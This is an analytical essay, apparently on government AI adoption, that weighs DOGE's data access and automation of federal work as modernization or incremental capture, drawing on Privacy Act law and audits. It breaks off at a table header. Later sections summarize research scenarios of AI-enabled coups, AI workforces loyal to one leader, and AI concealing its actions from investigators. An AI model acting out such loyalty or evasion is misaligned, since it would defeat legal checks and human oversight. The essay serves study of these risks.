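# Routine AI Adoption in Government as a Path to Incremental Capture

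## What incremental capture means, and what DOGE was

Incremental capture happens when a small group gains lasting control of state functions through a series of steps, none of which is by itself a seizure of power. Most of these steps look like office upgrades. A department gives new staff access to its data, joins its databases to another department's, or automates decisions about who qualifies for a benefit. Officials call this modernization, by which they mean replacing or connecting government systems to make them cheaper, faster or more accurate. Some scholars argue that together, these steps can give a few people control of the state. Others see the same steps as ordinary reform, ordinary lawbreaking or incompetence.

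One such step took place in early 2025 at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel department. OPM's systems hold personal information on tens of millions of past, current and aspiring federal employees, as the federal judge Denise Cote wrote in *Opinion and Order* (2025). Between 20 January and 6 March, OPM gave 20 people from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House initiative, access to at least 14 of those systems, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*. Nearly all of the permissions were administrative, which can include changing records or controlling other users' access as well as reading records.

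As an IT project, this is unremarkable. Somebody has to replace old personnel software, and the engineers who do it need to see how it works. A new team can't know in its first week which systems it will rebuild, so a manager in a hurry grants broad access. The government gave a similar explanation, saying that DOGE staff had modernization duties under the president's orders and needed broad access to carry them out, as Biometric Update reports in *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law*.

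But the same grant changes who controls the government's records of its own workforce. Someone with administrative-level access can look up many federal employees, and may be able to alter their records and lock other people out. OPM's technology office temporarily revoked the access of career database administrators, Biometric Update reports, citing internal emails. The database would also be a good place to start for anyone deciding which employees to dismiss. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, leans toward this darker reading in the foreword to her office's *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), where she describes brazen violations of privacy in the name of modernizing IT and fighting waste. Cote held in October 2026 that the access was unlawful, but that does not settle which reading is right, because whether a grant of access is legal does not determine how much lasting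 power it moves.

### Three marks of capture

To be worth anything, then, the label has to rest on things an outsider could observe. Three marks will do:

1. Concentration: control that many officials once shared passes to a few.
2. Use beyond the stated purpose: those few use the control for ends that the official reason does not cover.
3. Difficulty of reversal: later officials, courts or voters cannot easily undo the change.

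Concentrated control, changes of purpose and difficulty of reversal are each common in governments that nobody has captured. A state that merges a dozen payroll offices into one has concentrated control, and most people would call that tidying up. A newly elected president also concentrates control by replacing the top layer of every department, and voters chose the president partly to do it. Agencies find new uses for old data, sometimes on instructions from the legislature. Almost every large computer system is hard to get rid of. People should worry about the combination, where a few officials hold the control, they use it for something other than what they said, and nobody can readily take it back.

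The marks concern events, not motives. That makes them easier to check, since people seldom write down a plan to take over a ministry. But an official who only wanted efficiency could satisfy all of them, so meeting them doesn't show that a takeover was deliberate.

At OPM, concentration is the easiest to examine, because system permissions leave a record. Use beyond the stated purpose is harder to establish, because it requires evidence of what the 20 people did with their access. Reversal depends on what is being reversed. An administrator can withdraw a permission in an afternoon, but that doesn't erase a copy already made or undo a dismissal that the access helped carry out.

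Access to data is only one of the steps in dispute. There are five kinds, and each has a routine justification alongside a possible effect on control:

1. Data access: an agency gives named people permission to view, copy or change its records (a data-access grant), so that they can repair or audit a system, and they can then see whatever else is in it.
2. Linked databases: agencies join their record systems so that a user can search together what several of them hold on one person, which helps to catch improper payments and also produces a file that no single agency had before.
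3. Automated decisions: software decides cases that an official used to decide, which is faster and more uniform, and may shift discretion (the room to choose how, when and against whom to apply a rule) to whoever sets the software's rules.
4. AI in place of civil servants: a government replaces staff with AI systems, which saves salaries and may remove people who could have delayed, questioned or refused an order.
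5. One vendor: an agency buys so much from a single supplier that switching would cost too much or take too long, a condition known as vendor lock-in, which gets it a working system quickly and may give the supplier a hold over it.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 sets rules for the two kinds of step that concern data. Its origins fit both readings of the OPM episode. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)*, traces the Act to a change in technology. Agencies began using large data-processing computers in the 1950s, and three congressional committees held hearings on the privacy risks between 1966 and 1971. *Data, Democracy, and DOGE* (2025) emphasizes Watergate, when the public learned how much information the government had collected on citizens and how officials could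 use it for political ends.

The Privacy Act applies to a "system of records", which the U.S. Code defines under *Government Organization and Employees* as a group of records under an agency's control from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. It does not cover files that mention people but that nobody looks up by person. The act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. The Congressional Research Service notes that the term "agency" excludes the president's immediate personal staff and White House units whose sole function is to advise and assist him, so the act does not bind them.

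Within that scope, an agency may not disclose a record to any person or to another agency unless the individual it concerns has requested or agreed to the disclosure in writing. The act lists thirteen exceptions, and most of the argument about DOGE is over two of them.

The need-to-know exception lets an agency show a record to its own officers and employees who need it to perform their duties. Whether it covers a newcomer therefore depends on whether that person really works for the agency and whether the job requires that particular record. For most disclosures, an agency must write down the date, nature, purpose and recipient, and keep that account for at least five years. Need-to-know disclosures are exempt from this accounting rule, so if a visiting engineer counts as agency staff, the rule does not require the agency to note what the engineer looked at, although the system's security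 logs may show it.

"Routine use" covers disclosures of records outside the agency. The new purpose must be compatible with the one for which the agency collected the information. The agency must also describe the use in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and allow at least 30 days for public comment if the use is new. "Compatible" is a broad term. *The "Routine Use" Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026) gives the example of an agency sharing employee data with a payroll contractor, but also includes Medicare's disclosures to the Department of Justice for fraud prosecutions. Those disclosures qualify because they protect the integrity of the program, even though people don't enrol in Medicare to help prosecutors.

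Agencies must also secure the information they hold, with "appropriate administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" against threats that could cause people substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. Congress did not specify a technique. One standard way to meet the duty is least privilege, which gives users only the access their assigned work needs, and OPM told the court that it followed that rule. Safeguards can be weak at other agencies too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined DOGE's access to payment systems at the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service and made six recommendations. Two of them were to make sure that staff agree to follow the security rules and to configure tools that block unencrypted payment information from being sent out. The bureau accepted three recommendations and did not state a position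 on the others.

In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, the automated comparison of two sets of records. They apply when agencies match records to check who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover payments or debts under benefit programs, and when they match federal personnel and payroll files. The agencies must first sign a written agreement that states the purpose, the legal authority, the data they will match and an estimate of any savings. They must send it to committees in both houses of Congress at least 30 days before it takes effect. The agreement lasts at most 18 months and can be extended once, by a year.

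The matching rules also normally require an agency to verify the information independently before it cuts someone's benefit because of a match, tell the person what it found, and allow time to contest it. But Congress wrote the rules for matches involving benefits and payrolls, and it exempted many matches, including those for tax administration and foreign counterintelligence. An agency that links databases for a purpose the rules don't cover has to follow only the general rules on consent and its exceptions.

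The act's enforcement provisions are weak. A person harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000, but has to show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully. An official who willfully makes a disclosure he knows the act forbids commits a misdemeanor and can be fined up to $5,000. The Congressional Research Service points out that in disclosure suits, the act does not let courts order the agency to stop. People who want such an order have to use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts block or set aside agency actions that are not in accordance with law. This gap matters for capture because damages awarded after the fact do little to change who is in control.

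### What DOGE was

President Donald Trump created DOGE, which was never a department, by executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit dating from 2014, as the US DOGE Service (USDS). It also set up a temporary organization inside USDS that would end on 4 July 2026. The stated purpose was to modernize federal technology and software to maximize efficiency and productivity.

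Trump also told every agency head to form a DOGE Team of at least four employees, typically a lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney. Agency heads chose the members in consultation with the USDS administrator, and the team leads coordinated their work with USDS. The members' status as agency employees matters because they can claim the Privacy Act's need-to-know exception more easily than someone from the White House could. Agencies have since defended DOGE's access on that ground.

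The order required agency heads to take all necessary steps to give USDS "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, software systems, and IT systems". Trump also set aside earlier executive orders and regulations that might stand in the way, so far as a president can amend them directly. He could not set aside the Privacy Act, which is a statute, and the order required agencies to act consistently with the law and USDS to follow rigorous data protection standards. The order also called for agency networks and systems to work with one another. DOGE's founding document therefore included two of the five kinds of step, data access and linked systems. Even if agencies proceeded carefully, opening every unclassified system to one office near the president is, on paper, a large concentration of access.

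Within weeks, "modernizing software" no longer fully described what people with DOGE access were in government to do. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) lists the orders that followed in February 2025. They required agencies to prepare large-scale staff cuts, consult their DOGE team leads on hiring plans, review regulations with their DOGE teams, and build central systems that recorded every contract and grant payment. Trump gave these instructions in public, so they are poor evidence of a hidden purpose.

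The total number of such people is still uncertain. GAO identified 206 who held White House positions between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2026, four of whom the administration described as leaders. The 206 do not include team members who worked only at agencies. Twenty-seven of them were special government employees, temporary appointees who may serve no more than 130 days in a year and often keep outside jobs. Trump called the businessman Elon Musk the leader of the whole effort, but GAO could not establish what position Musk had held before he left in May 2025, because the White House did not supply the records. Ten of the 25 agencies GAO contacted had not provided what it requested by its July 2026 cutoff.

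DOGE's end was just as unclear. In November 2025 OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that DOGE "doesn't exist" as a centralized entity, then said its principles remained "alive and well" (Fortune, 2025). By April 2026 USDS had about 90 employees and was hiring, according to one of its directors in FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says*. He described the work as technology strategy for agencies, which is much closer to the old Digital Service's work than to the cuts of 2025.

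The temporary organization ended on schedule. DOGE announced that its formal mission was over and that the fight against waste, fraud and abuse would continue, Fox Business reports in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). Under the order, the termination left every other provision in force, including those on USDS. Cote also found in her October ruling that the work outlined in the order had not ended, FedScoop reports in *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*.

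Nearly two dozen people who had entered government through DOGE's hiring or vetting were still there in July 2026, according to a Washington Post analysis that beSpacific excerpted as *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). They are a tiny share of the federal workforce, though one of them, Gavin Kliger, is chief data officer at the Pentagon. The White House asked for $35 million for DOGE in fiscal 2027, while its budget director, Russell Vought, told a House hearing that there would be no closing report on what DOGE had done, according to FedScoop's *No plans for a DOGE after-action report, Russell Vought says*.

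GAO reviewed DOGE's access at six agencies but could not determine how far that access extended or whether staff had followed the security rules, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

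## The case for treating these changes as modernization

People who defend DOGE's access to federal data mostly say it needs no special explanation. Leland Dudek, then acting head of the Social Security Administration, called sharing data with DOGE "a matter of common sense", according to The Washington Post's *DOGE aims to pool federal data, putting personal information at risk* (2025). He said that his agency had long exchanged records with other agencies to get benefit payments right, and that the public rightly expected its money to be managed responsibly. White House spokesman Harrison Fields said that DOGE was helping Trump modernize the government and that secure data-sharing was eliminating fraud.

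On this view, any large organization with old computers eventually links its databases and automates its casework, and anyone who thinks this is a takeover should have to prove it. The view draws on four claims: scattered data wastes money, slow procedures hurt people who depend on benefits, voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and most government AI does routine work.

### What scattered data costs

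Agencies estimated that they made about $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*. These are payments that an agency should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount. Overpayments account for 82 percent of the total. The rest includes $10 billion in underpayments and $14 billion in payments with too little paperwork to show whether they were correct. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from Medicare, Medicaid, food stamps, the Earned Income Tax Credit and a pandemic grant program for shuttered venues.

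GAO puts federal outlays that year at about $7 trillion, so improper payments were a little under 3 percent of spending. They rose by $24 billion from 2024, largely because some programs reported estimates they had not reported the year before. The improper-payment total also leaves out some risky programs, such as the main federal cash-assistance program for poor families.

GAO's estimate of fraud is larger and much less certain. *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimates that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, or 3 to 7 percent of what it commits to spend. GAO started from data for 2018 to 2022 on prosecutions, inspectors general's investigations and fraud that agencies had confirmed. It then ran a simulation many times under different assumptions, including some about undetected fraud, and 90 percent of the estimated losses fell in that range. The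 White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) disagreed with the estimate, but GAO stands by it while warning that it is sensitive to the assumptions.

The fraud and improper-payment estimates differ in scope and in what they measure, so it is a mistake to treat fraud as a subset of improper payments or to add the two figures together. The improper-payment figure covers 64 programs and mostly concerns whether payments followed the rules, so it includes clerks' honest errors and missing forms. The fraud figure covers every federal program and operation, including programs that publish no improper-payment estimate, and is meant to include deception that an ordinary payment review would miss. The upper estimate for fraud can therefore exceed the total for improper payments.

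The main federal tool for reducing both is Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that lets agencies check payees against databases such as lists of dead people and barred contractors. The agency is supposed to look into any match before it pays. A match doesn't automatically stop the payment or prove that the payee is ineligible. GAO's *Federal Data* (2026) found 2,074 federal awards to recipients who were on an exclusion list at the time, and warned that each would need its own review before anyone could call it improper.

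Agencies attributed about $766 billion in overpayments between 2021 and 2024 to problems with data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026). Of that money, 73 percent went out because staff failed to check data their agency could already access. In the other cases, the law or some other obstacle kept the agency from the data, or the data did not exist. For instance, no known database records how much of the year a child lives with each parent, though eligibility for some payments depends on it. The Treasury says error rates for refundable tax credits will not fall below 10 percent unless legislation restructures those programs, according to The Washington Times (2026).

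That 73 percent weakens the argument that the government needs much wider access to data, because an agency that ignores the database it has will not do better with a bigger one. Modernizers can reasonably reply that software will run the checks that staff forget. According to Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026), a Treasury official told lawmakers that the department wants every program to use Do Not Pay before deciding who gets money. She also wanted Treasury to be able to "ping" tax and Social Security records before it issues a payment. OMB said in August 2025 that Do Not Pay had so far failed as a comprehensive screen, and some agencies that use it report little benefit.

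GAO's recommendation supports the case for modernization more than any of the dollar figures do. GAO found errors or gaps in all nine of the data sources it tested, and attributed them to more than 30 years of laws and guidance that directed agencies to make their data compatible but gave no one the power to enforce it. It asked Congress to consider putting a single agency, such as the Treasury, in charge of standards for eligibility data. So a nonpartisan auditor wants to concentrate some authority over federal data, for reasons unrelated to any president. But GAO was asking for common formats and rules, set by an agency that Congress would choose, and a team can write those without administrative-level access to everyone's records.

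Matching works best against fraud that relies on a false identity. A clinic that uses a real patient's details to bill for a treatment it never gave will pass an identity check.

### Slow procedures and the people who wait

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. People who worry about it tend to see long approval chains as a harm in themselves, because a benefit that arrives late or in the wrong amount has partly failed. Agencies owed the $10 billion in underpayments but did not pay it. Overpayments can also hurt recipients if an agency relies on outdated income records and later asks for the money back.

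Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies. Hiring is slow, especially for jobs that need a security clearance, and pay is low by private-sector standards. Agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what software will be able to do by then. The culture is hierarchical and averse to risk. Several technologists who had turned a pilot into a working system said it mattered that their boss explicitly allowed them to experiment, and White House directives under both Biden and Trump sometimes helped them justify doing so. This is some of the better evidence that pressure from the top can help, since career staff were describing what had helped them.

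The pandemic relief programs paid out money before adequate identity checks were ready. For its *Fraud Prevention Alert*, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal watchdog for COVID spending, drew a random sample of 662,000 identity records from 67.5 million funded applications to two small-business loan programs and the pandemic unemployment programs. It asked the Social Security Administration whether the names, Social Security numbers and birth dates were genuine, and about 24,000 records did not fully match. From these the committee estimated that the programs had paid some $79 billion to applicants using about 1.4 million stolen or invalid Social Security numbers.

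Social Security answered in less than a week. Agencies could have asked the same questions before they paid, but new agreements to verify Social Security numbers can take a long time to negotiate. One of the loan programs didn't ask for a date of birth. The rules also hindered the watchdog. Social Security reported that 11,514 people in the sample whose details did match were now dead, but said the law did not let it tell the committee when they had died, so the committee had to ask Do Not Pay.

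The $79 billion is an estimate of potential fraud, and it includes payments to some people who did nothing wrong. The committee expects false positives from nicknames, typing errors and swapped first and last names, but it can't estimate how many because Social Security keeps its matching method secret. If the check had been in place, some honest applicants would have waited longer for emergency money. The committee also blames the removal of safeguards during the rush to pay people, so the pandemic is a better argument for building checks before an emergency than for speed in general.

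PRAC sent Social Security the details applicants had written and got back codes showing whether they matched, without ever obtaining the agency's own records. The committee could therefore find $79 billion in suspect payments without the kind of access that DOGE had at OPM. Estonia's linked registers can similarly exchange queries without being merged. The general case for modernization still stands, but anyone who cites pandemic fraud to justify administrative-level access to whole systems has to explain why a query would not have been enough.

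### Answering to the voters

Trump defended DOGE's young staff in February 2025 by taking responsibility for them: "They're doing it at my insistence" (Burg, 2025, *DOGE Has Accessed These Federal Systems in Bid to Tackle Waste*). This defense is more about democracy than software. Voters choose a president, the Constitution gives that president the executive power, and the president directs a workforce that nobody elected. If the president can't find out what the agencies are doing, or change it, voters have nobody to hold responsible. On this view, a civil service that can resist every president until he leaves office would look more captured than one that obeys.

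The complaint that officials can't see what is happening inside government has some basis. The Department of Defense has gone 15 years without reporting valid estimates of its improper payments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Housing and Urban Development has gone eight years without valid estimates for its two largest programs, which make up two-thirds of its spending. Trump's March 2025 order against "information silos" addressed this kind of complaint. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* agrees with his diagnosis that the bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, and notes that voters did too, but is wary of automation as the cure.

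Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has suggested that AI could also go through executive orders and policy memos to keep agencies' work "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A branch of the Department of Health and Human Services already uses two tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programs. Even Sanders and Schneier (2026), who are alarmed by much of the government's use of AI, grant in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that the objection here is mainly to the policy rather than the tools. Few people think agencies should be free to ignore lawful executive orders.

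This argument is a strong reply to anyone who considers presidential control of the agencies sinister in itself. It is a weaker defense of particular methods, because voters also elect Congress. Congress wrote the Privacy Act, so an official who insists on following it is also obeying elected people. Voters also need to be able to learn what the president's staff did in order to hold the president accountable. Employees at several departments told The Washington Post that DOGE staff could switch off the logs that track what users do, and workers said that many agencies had stopped recording who viewed or changed information. The employees spoke anonymously, and Fields said that every action complied with the law. If the employees were right, DOGE made it easier for the president to direct the executive branch while making it harder for voters to check what the branch did.

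### Mostly ordinary software

Government AI predates DOGE. In 2020, Trump's first administration ordered agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The Biden administration expanded the reporting and ran a hiring drive for AI specialists. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order when he returned to office, but OMB kept the inventories and the chief AI officers.

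The federal list of AI use cases for 2024, compiled under Biden, had 2,133 entries, according to CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). OMB's consolidated inventory of April 2026, which covers 2025, has 3,611, a rise of 69 percent. Some outlets say the number more than doubled because they start from a lower 2024 count of 1,757. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 2025 entries, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

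Part of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, more than a quarter of the total increase, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research projects it had previously left out. The rest of the government still added about 1,000 entries.

Most of the common types of AI use that agencies report look like ordinary office work, such as summarizing text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists a tool that summarizes clinical data and a voice bot for its call centers, and 102 reported uses across the government involve some version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies list 70 translation tools, up from 58 under Biden. Sanders and Schneier defend even the one that border officers use, arguing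 that an officer with a competent machine translator is better than one who can't communicate at all.

The inventory also undercounts the most routine uses, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report everyday commercial AI in bulk, since listing every instance would be impracticable. Its other omissions are more serious. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to report, other agencies can leave out national security uses, and Brookings notes that the inventory does not account for AI deployed through DOGE. The inventory therefore can't show that DOGE's tools were ordinary.

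Some of the systems that agencies do list go well beyond clerical work. The Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to predict which new inmates will misbehave, and Veterans Affairs is working on one that would listen to calls to its crisis line and assess the caller's risk of suicide. Sanders and Schneier think the government could run any of these programs responsibly, and they note that prisons have used statistics to classify inmates for decades. Agencies class 445 entries as "high-impact", about 12 percent of the total. The share was over 16 percent in 2024, but the definition was broader then. Biden's rule covered systems that "significantly influence" an outcome, while Trump's covers only those that are the principal basis for it. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the information on safeguards that OMB requires.

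Most of the 3,611 government AI entries are mundane, but the concern about capture doesn't depend on most of them being dangerous. A single tool that screens every grant application for compliance with the president's orders could shift more power than all 70 translation tools.

### What its defenders concede, and what would count against them

The auditors and watchdogs concede the most, accepting that matches produce false alarms, that a match is only a reason to look further, and that some errors will persist however well the databases connect. DOGE's political defenders concede less. Burg reported that Representative James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, allowed that "real innovation isn't clean and tidy", but his remark sets no limit on how much disorder is acceptable.

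In these statements, Comer, Fields and Dudek did not say what finding would change their minds. But the administration did make claims that can be checked. The Treasury told Congress in February 2025 that DOGE staff had "read-only" access to its payment system, which can be checked against the system's permissions. Fields said that every action was legal, but Cote has already found that the access at OPM broke the law, although other judges have accepted some of the government's arguments.

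The claim about savings is the easiest to track over time. The rise in improper payments in 2025 is weak evidence about DOGE's effect, because so much of it came from new reporting. Three programs did report substantial declines, but only one agency gave a reason. HHS attributed a $2.9 billion fall in improper payments in traditional Medicare to better controls on prior authorization, in which the government checks that a treatment meets the rules before a provider delivers it. That procedural improvement did not require pooling the government's records. The Treasury official who wants every program to use Do Not Pay said in January 2026 that all of them were on track to make full use of it by the end of the fiscal year in September. If she is right about what the system can do, the overpayments that agencies blame on unchecked data should start to fall.

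## The case that the changes add up to capture

Scholars who fear capture worry that the software that saves the government money could also let far fewer people run the state. They accept the savings, and several want the government to use more AI, but a fall in overpayments would not do much to ease their worry. They write mostly about AI that does the work of civil servants, because the officials who carry out an order can also obstruct it.

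### Government at the press of a button

Three weeks after Trump created DOGE, Schneier and Sanders (2025) warned in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* about what would follow the staff cuts. An official tracking Musk's team had told The Washington Post that its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines." That is one anonymous official's reading of DOGE's plans, but the argument Schneier and Sanders go on to make applies to any leader.

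An executive order often has no real effect until public servants change what they do. There are so many of them, and so many stay on from one president to the next, that sudden change is difficult. A president who wants an agency to behave differently has to persuade its staff or replace them, which is an enormous job. If AI systems do the staff's work, he only has to swap one model for another or edit its prompt, the written instructions it follows. One such edit could steer a welfare program toward one group and away from another, determine whom immigration officers investigate first, or turn a regulator's attention away from a favored company.

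Congress would lose influence too. No statute settles every case, so officials have to use judgment in applying it, and today many of them share that discretion. With AI, most of it would belong to whoever writes the system's instructions, and that person could defeat what Congress intended without changing the law.

Schneier and Sanders grant that this power could also let a newly elected government quickly do what its voters wanted, a point close to the democratic defense of DOGE. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI as a "power-enhancing technology" that would help both those who want to distribute power and those who want to centralize it. If that is right, the danger comes from removing the officials, which AI makes practical.

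The single prompt is a simplification. The federal inventory mostly lists separate tools in separate agencies, so a president who wanted to redirect them all would need many people's help. The scenario becomes more realistic if agencies come to rely on a few shared, general-purpose systems.

### Perfect enforcement and the president's proxy

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, describes five ways AI could strengthen a president. AI-driven threats could keep emergency powers in effect more or less permanently. Automated messaging could flood public debate with the government's own speech. Secrecy combined with opaque software could make military and intelligence decisions impossible to oversee. The other two, "perfect enforcement" and AI as a "cognitive proxy" for the president, bear most directly on routine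 government.

The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, far more than anyone can enforce, so prosecutors and agencies have to choose cases. The Supreme Court presumes that judges can't review a decision not to enforce, because agencies must ration their resources. AI could make perfect enforcement possible by ending the need to ration. Rozenshtein imagines a president who has the Department of Homeland Security build one system that finds every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each, which officers then carry out.

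He thinks the Constitution might allow this. It requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, so a president could say that he was just being thorough, or even that he had no choice. Treating identical violations the same way might also satisfy the guarantee of equal protection. But Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases. If the software pursues all of them, total punishment rises well beyond what any legislator voted for.

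Enforcing every law against everyone would be harsh, but it would not by itself favor a small group. A leader gains more if software detects everyone's violations and he chooses which ones to pursue. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that governments have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully, and that cheap AI labor could let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. Perfect detection with selective enforcement would meet the first two marks of capture, while perfect enforcement as Rozenshtein describes it might meet only the first.

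The cognitive proxy concerns control inside the government. Under the unitary executive theory, all executive authority belongs to the president, so he must be able to control how every part of the branch uses it. Rozenshtein says this has always been impossible in practice, because one person can't supervise nearly three million employees, and even an energetic president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues.

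To build a proxy, engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts until it could predict what he would want. Agencies would then run their memos, agendas and recommendations through the model, which would flag anything that departed from his priorities. They would have a prediction of his view even on matters he had never considered, such as wetlands permits and organic labels. From time to time, staff would show him a sample of the model's decisions and correct it where he disagreed. *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an Executive Functions interview with Rozenshtein about the lecture, calls such a system a presidential "oracle". The tools that search for grants in conflict with Trump's diversity orders already do a narrow version of this.

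Rozenshtein's real example is DOGE's handling of the "Fork in the Road" email, which offered federal employees deferred resignation in January 2025. He says DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to sort the replies. DOGE later asked employees to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to judge whether their work was mission critical. He infers that the same technology could judge loyalty or dissent. It probably could, but he gives no example of anyone using it that way, and sorting replies to a mass email is ordinary office work.

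Rozenshtein's first four mechanisms expand what a president can do, while the proxy gives the president more control over how the executive branch does it. He expects them to reinforce one another. For instance, a president can do more with emergency powers if he can apply them through every agency at once.

Supporters of unitary executive theory could welcome all of these changes on the same democratic grounds that DOGE's defenders give. Rozenshtein describes software that aligns millions of decisions with one elected president's preferences as the theory's absurd but logical conclusion. He replies that bureaucratic friction may be part of what protects people from tyranny. This friction arises because many people must cooperate to carry out an order, and they can delay, question or refuse it. He does not oppose government AI, and says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in any remedy.

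### What goes when the officials go

The friction in that reply has several parts, which O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, separate:

1. Refusal: an official who gets an illegal order has reasons to say no, because the law protects him from punishment at work, a later president might prosecute him, and he may simply find the order repugnant. An AI system has none of these reasons, though designers could build it to refuse illegal instructions (a proposal called law-following AI).
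2. Leaks: employees who spoke up helped expose the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the secrets in the Pentagon Papers. Engineers will build government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work.
3. Speed: a judge can block only what has not already happened. If software finishes before anyone reaches a court, the injured person is left to sue afterward, and that may be an inadequate remedy.
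4. Attribution: AI systems can act online without revealing whose they are. If one hacked a rival politician, investigators might struggle to trace it to the responsible official.

O'Keefe and his coauthors present the growth of executive power as a hypothesis and acknowledge that AI has yet to transform the executive branch. They also explain why the executive might benefit more than Congress or the courts. One authority can control data centers and models more easily than it can control millions of workers, and the executive can act as one body, while Congress has to get hundreds of partisan members to agree.

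Forethought, a research group, takes the argument about refusal furthest. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, so power is never entirely in one person's hands. A leader with an AI workforce loyal to him alone would no longer need those people's cooperation. In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders AI into every part of the executive branch, tells the systems to put his directives first, and allows only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign in protest, he replaces them with more AI, and the courts, under pressure, let him continue.

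This would take AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and public administration, well beyond the systems available in April 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect such systems to be blindly loyal by default, since lawmakers and the public would press for ones that follow the law. They worry more about cases where it's unclear what the law requires. A president has real authority over his staff, and in a constitutional crisis the branches may disagree about whether an order is legal. A system that defers to the president whenever the law is disputed would side with him in such a crisis.

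### A plan, an opportunity or a drift

People who say these changes add up to capture can mean different things. One is a planned takeover, in which a leader decides to seize lasting control and picks reforms that help him do it. To show this, a critic needs evidence of intent, such as private instructions or a system whose design makes no sense for its official purpose. Several of Forethought's scenarios are planned takeovers. They end in an open seizure of power, so only the preparation is incremental.

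In the opportunistic version, nobody needs a plan at the start. Engineers build a database to catch fraud, and years later a leader notices that it would also help him find his critics. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power would try only if they happened to find themselves able to. Schneier and Sanders also have this version in mind when they warn about future authoritarians. Evidence for this version is easier to get, because an auditor can examine what a system permits and whether anyone has used it for another purpose.

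*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a drift that nobody intends. States serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff the police and administer the law. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. AI could have a similar effect everywhere. Each government would adopt it for understandable reasons: it is cheaper than staff, rival states are using it, and it doesn't challenge its superiors. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI what laws to pass and how to write them. Changes in the economy and culture would add to the pressure, since companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence the rules.

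But it is unclear who would end up in charge. Kulveit and his colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems, with no group of humans in control. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) predicts that control will move from the ruler to his secretariat, which decides what he sees and drafts what he signs. The Washington Examiner headline about AI making the swamp "unfireable" also suggests that a president would find the bureaucracy harder to command. On these accounts, automating the government would weaken the president, which is nearly the opposite of what Rozenshtein expects.

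Drift therefore counts as incremental capture only if a few people end up with the control. That could happen without a plan, if each administration automated a little more for its own convenience and whoever held office inherited the result. Rozenshtein seems to mean something like this when he says that the country might arrive at autocracy "not through a coup, but through code", and that it is choosing incrementally, often without realizing it.

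The opportunistic version is the easiest to defend because it explains how a small group comes to hold the power without anyone having plotted it when the systems were built. It is also the hardest to rule out in advance, since an honest official today can't promise how his successors will behave.

### Why approving each step can fail

Suppose a government considers five reforms, one after another. In this invented example, each reform brings 3 units of benefit and 1 unit of risk. Every pair of reforms in place adds 1 more unit of risk, because the reforms make each other more dangerous. For instance, one reform might let a leader identify the officials who oppose him, while another lets him reassign them automatically.

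| Reform | Benefit | Risk judged alone | Risk with interactions | Running net gain |
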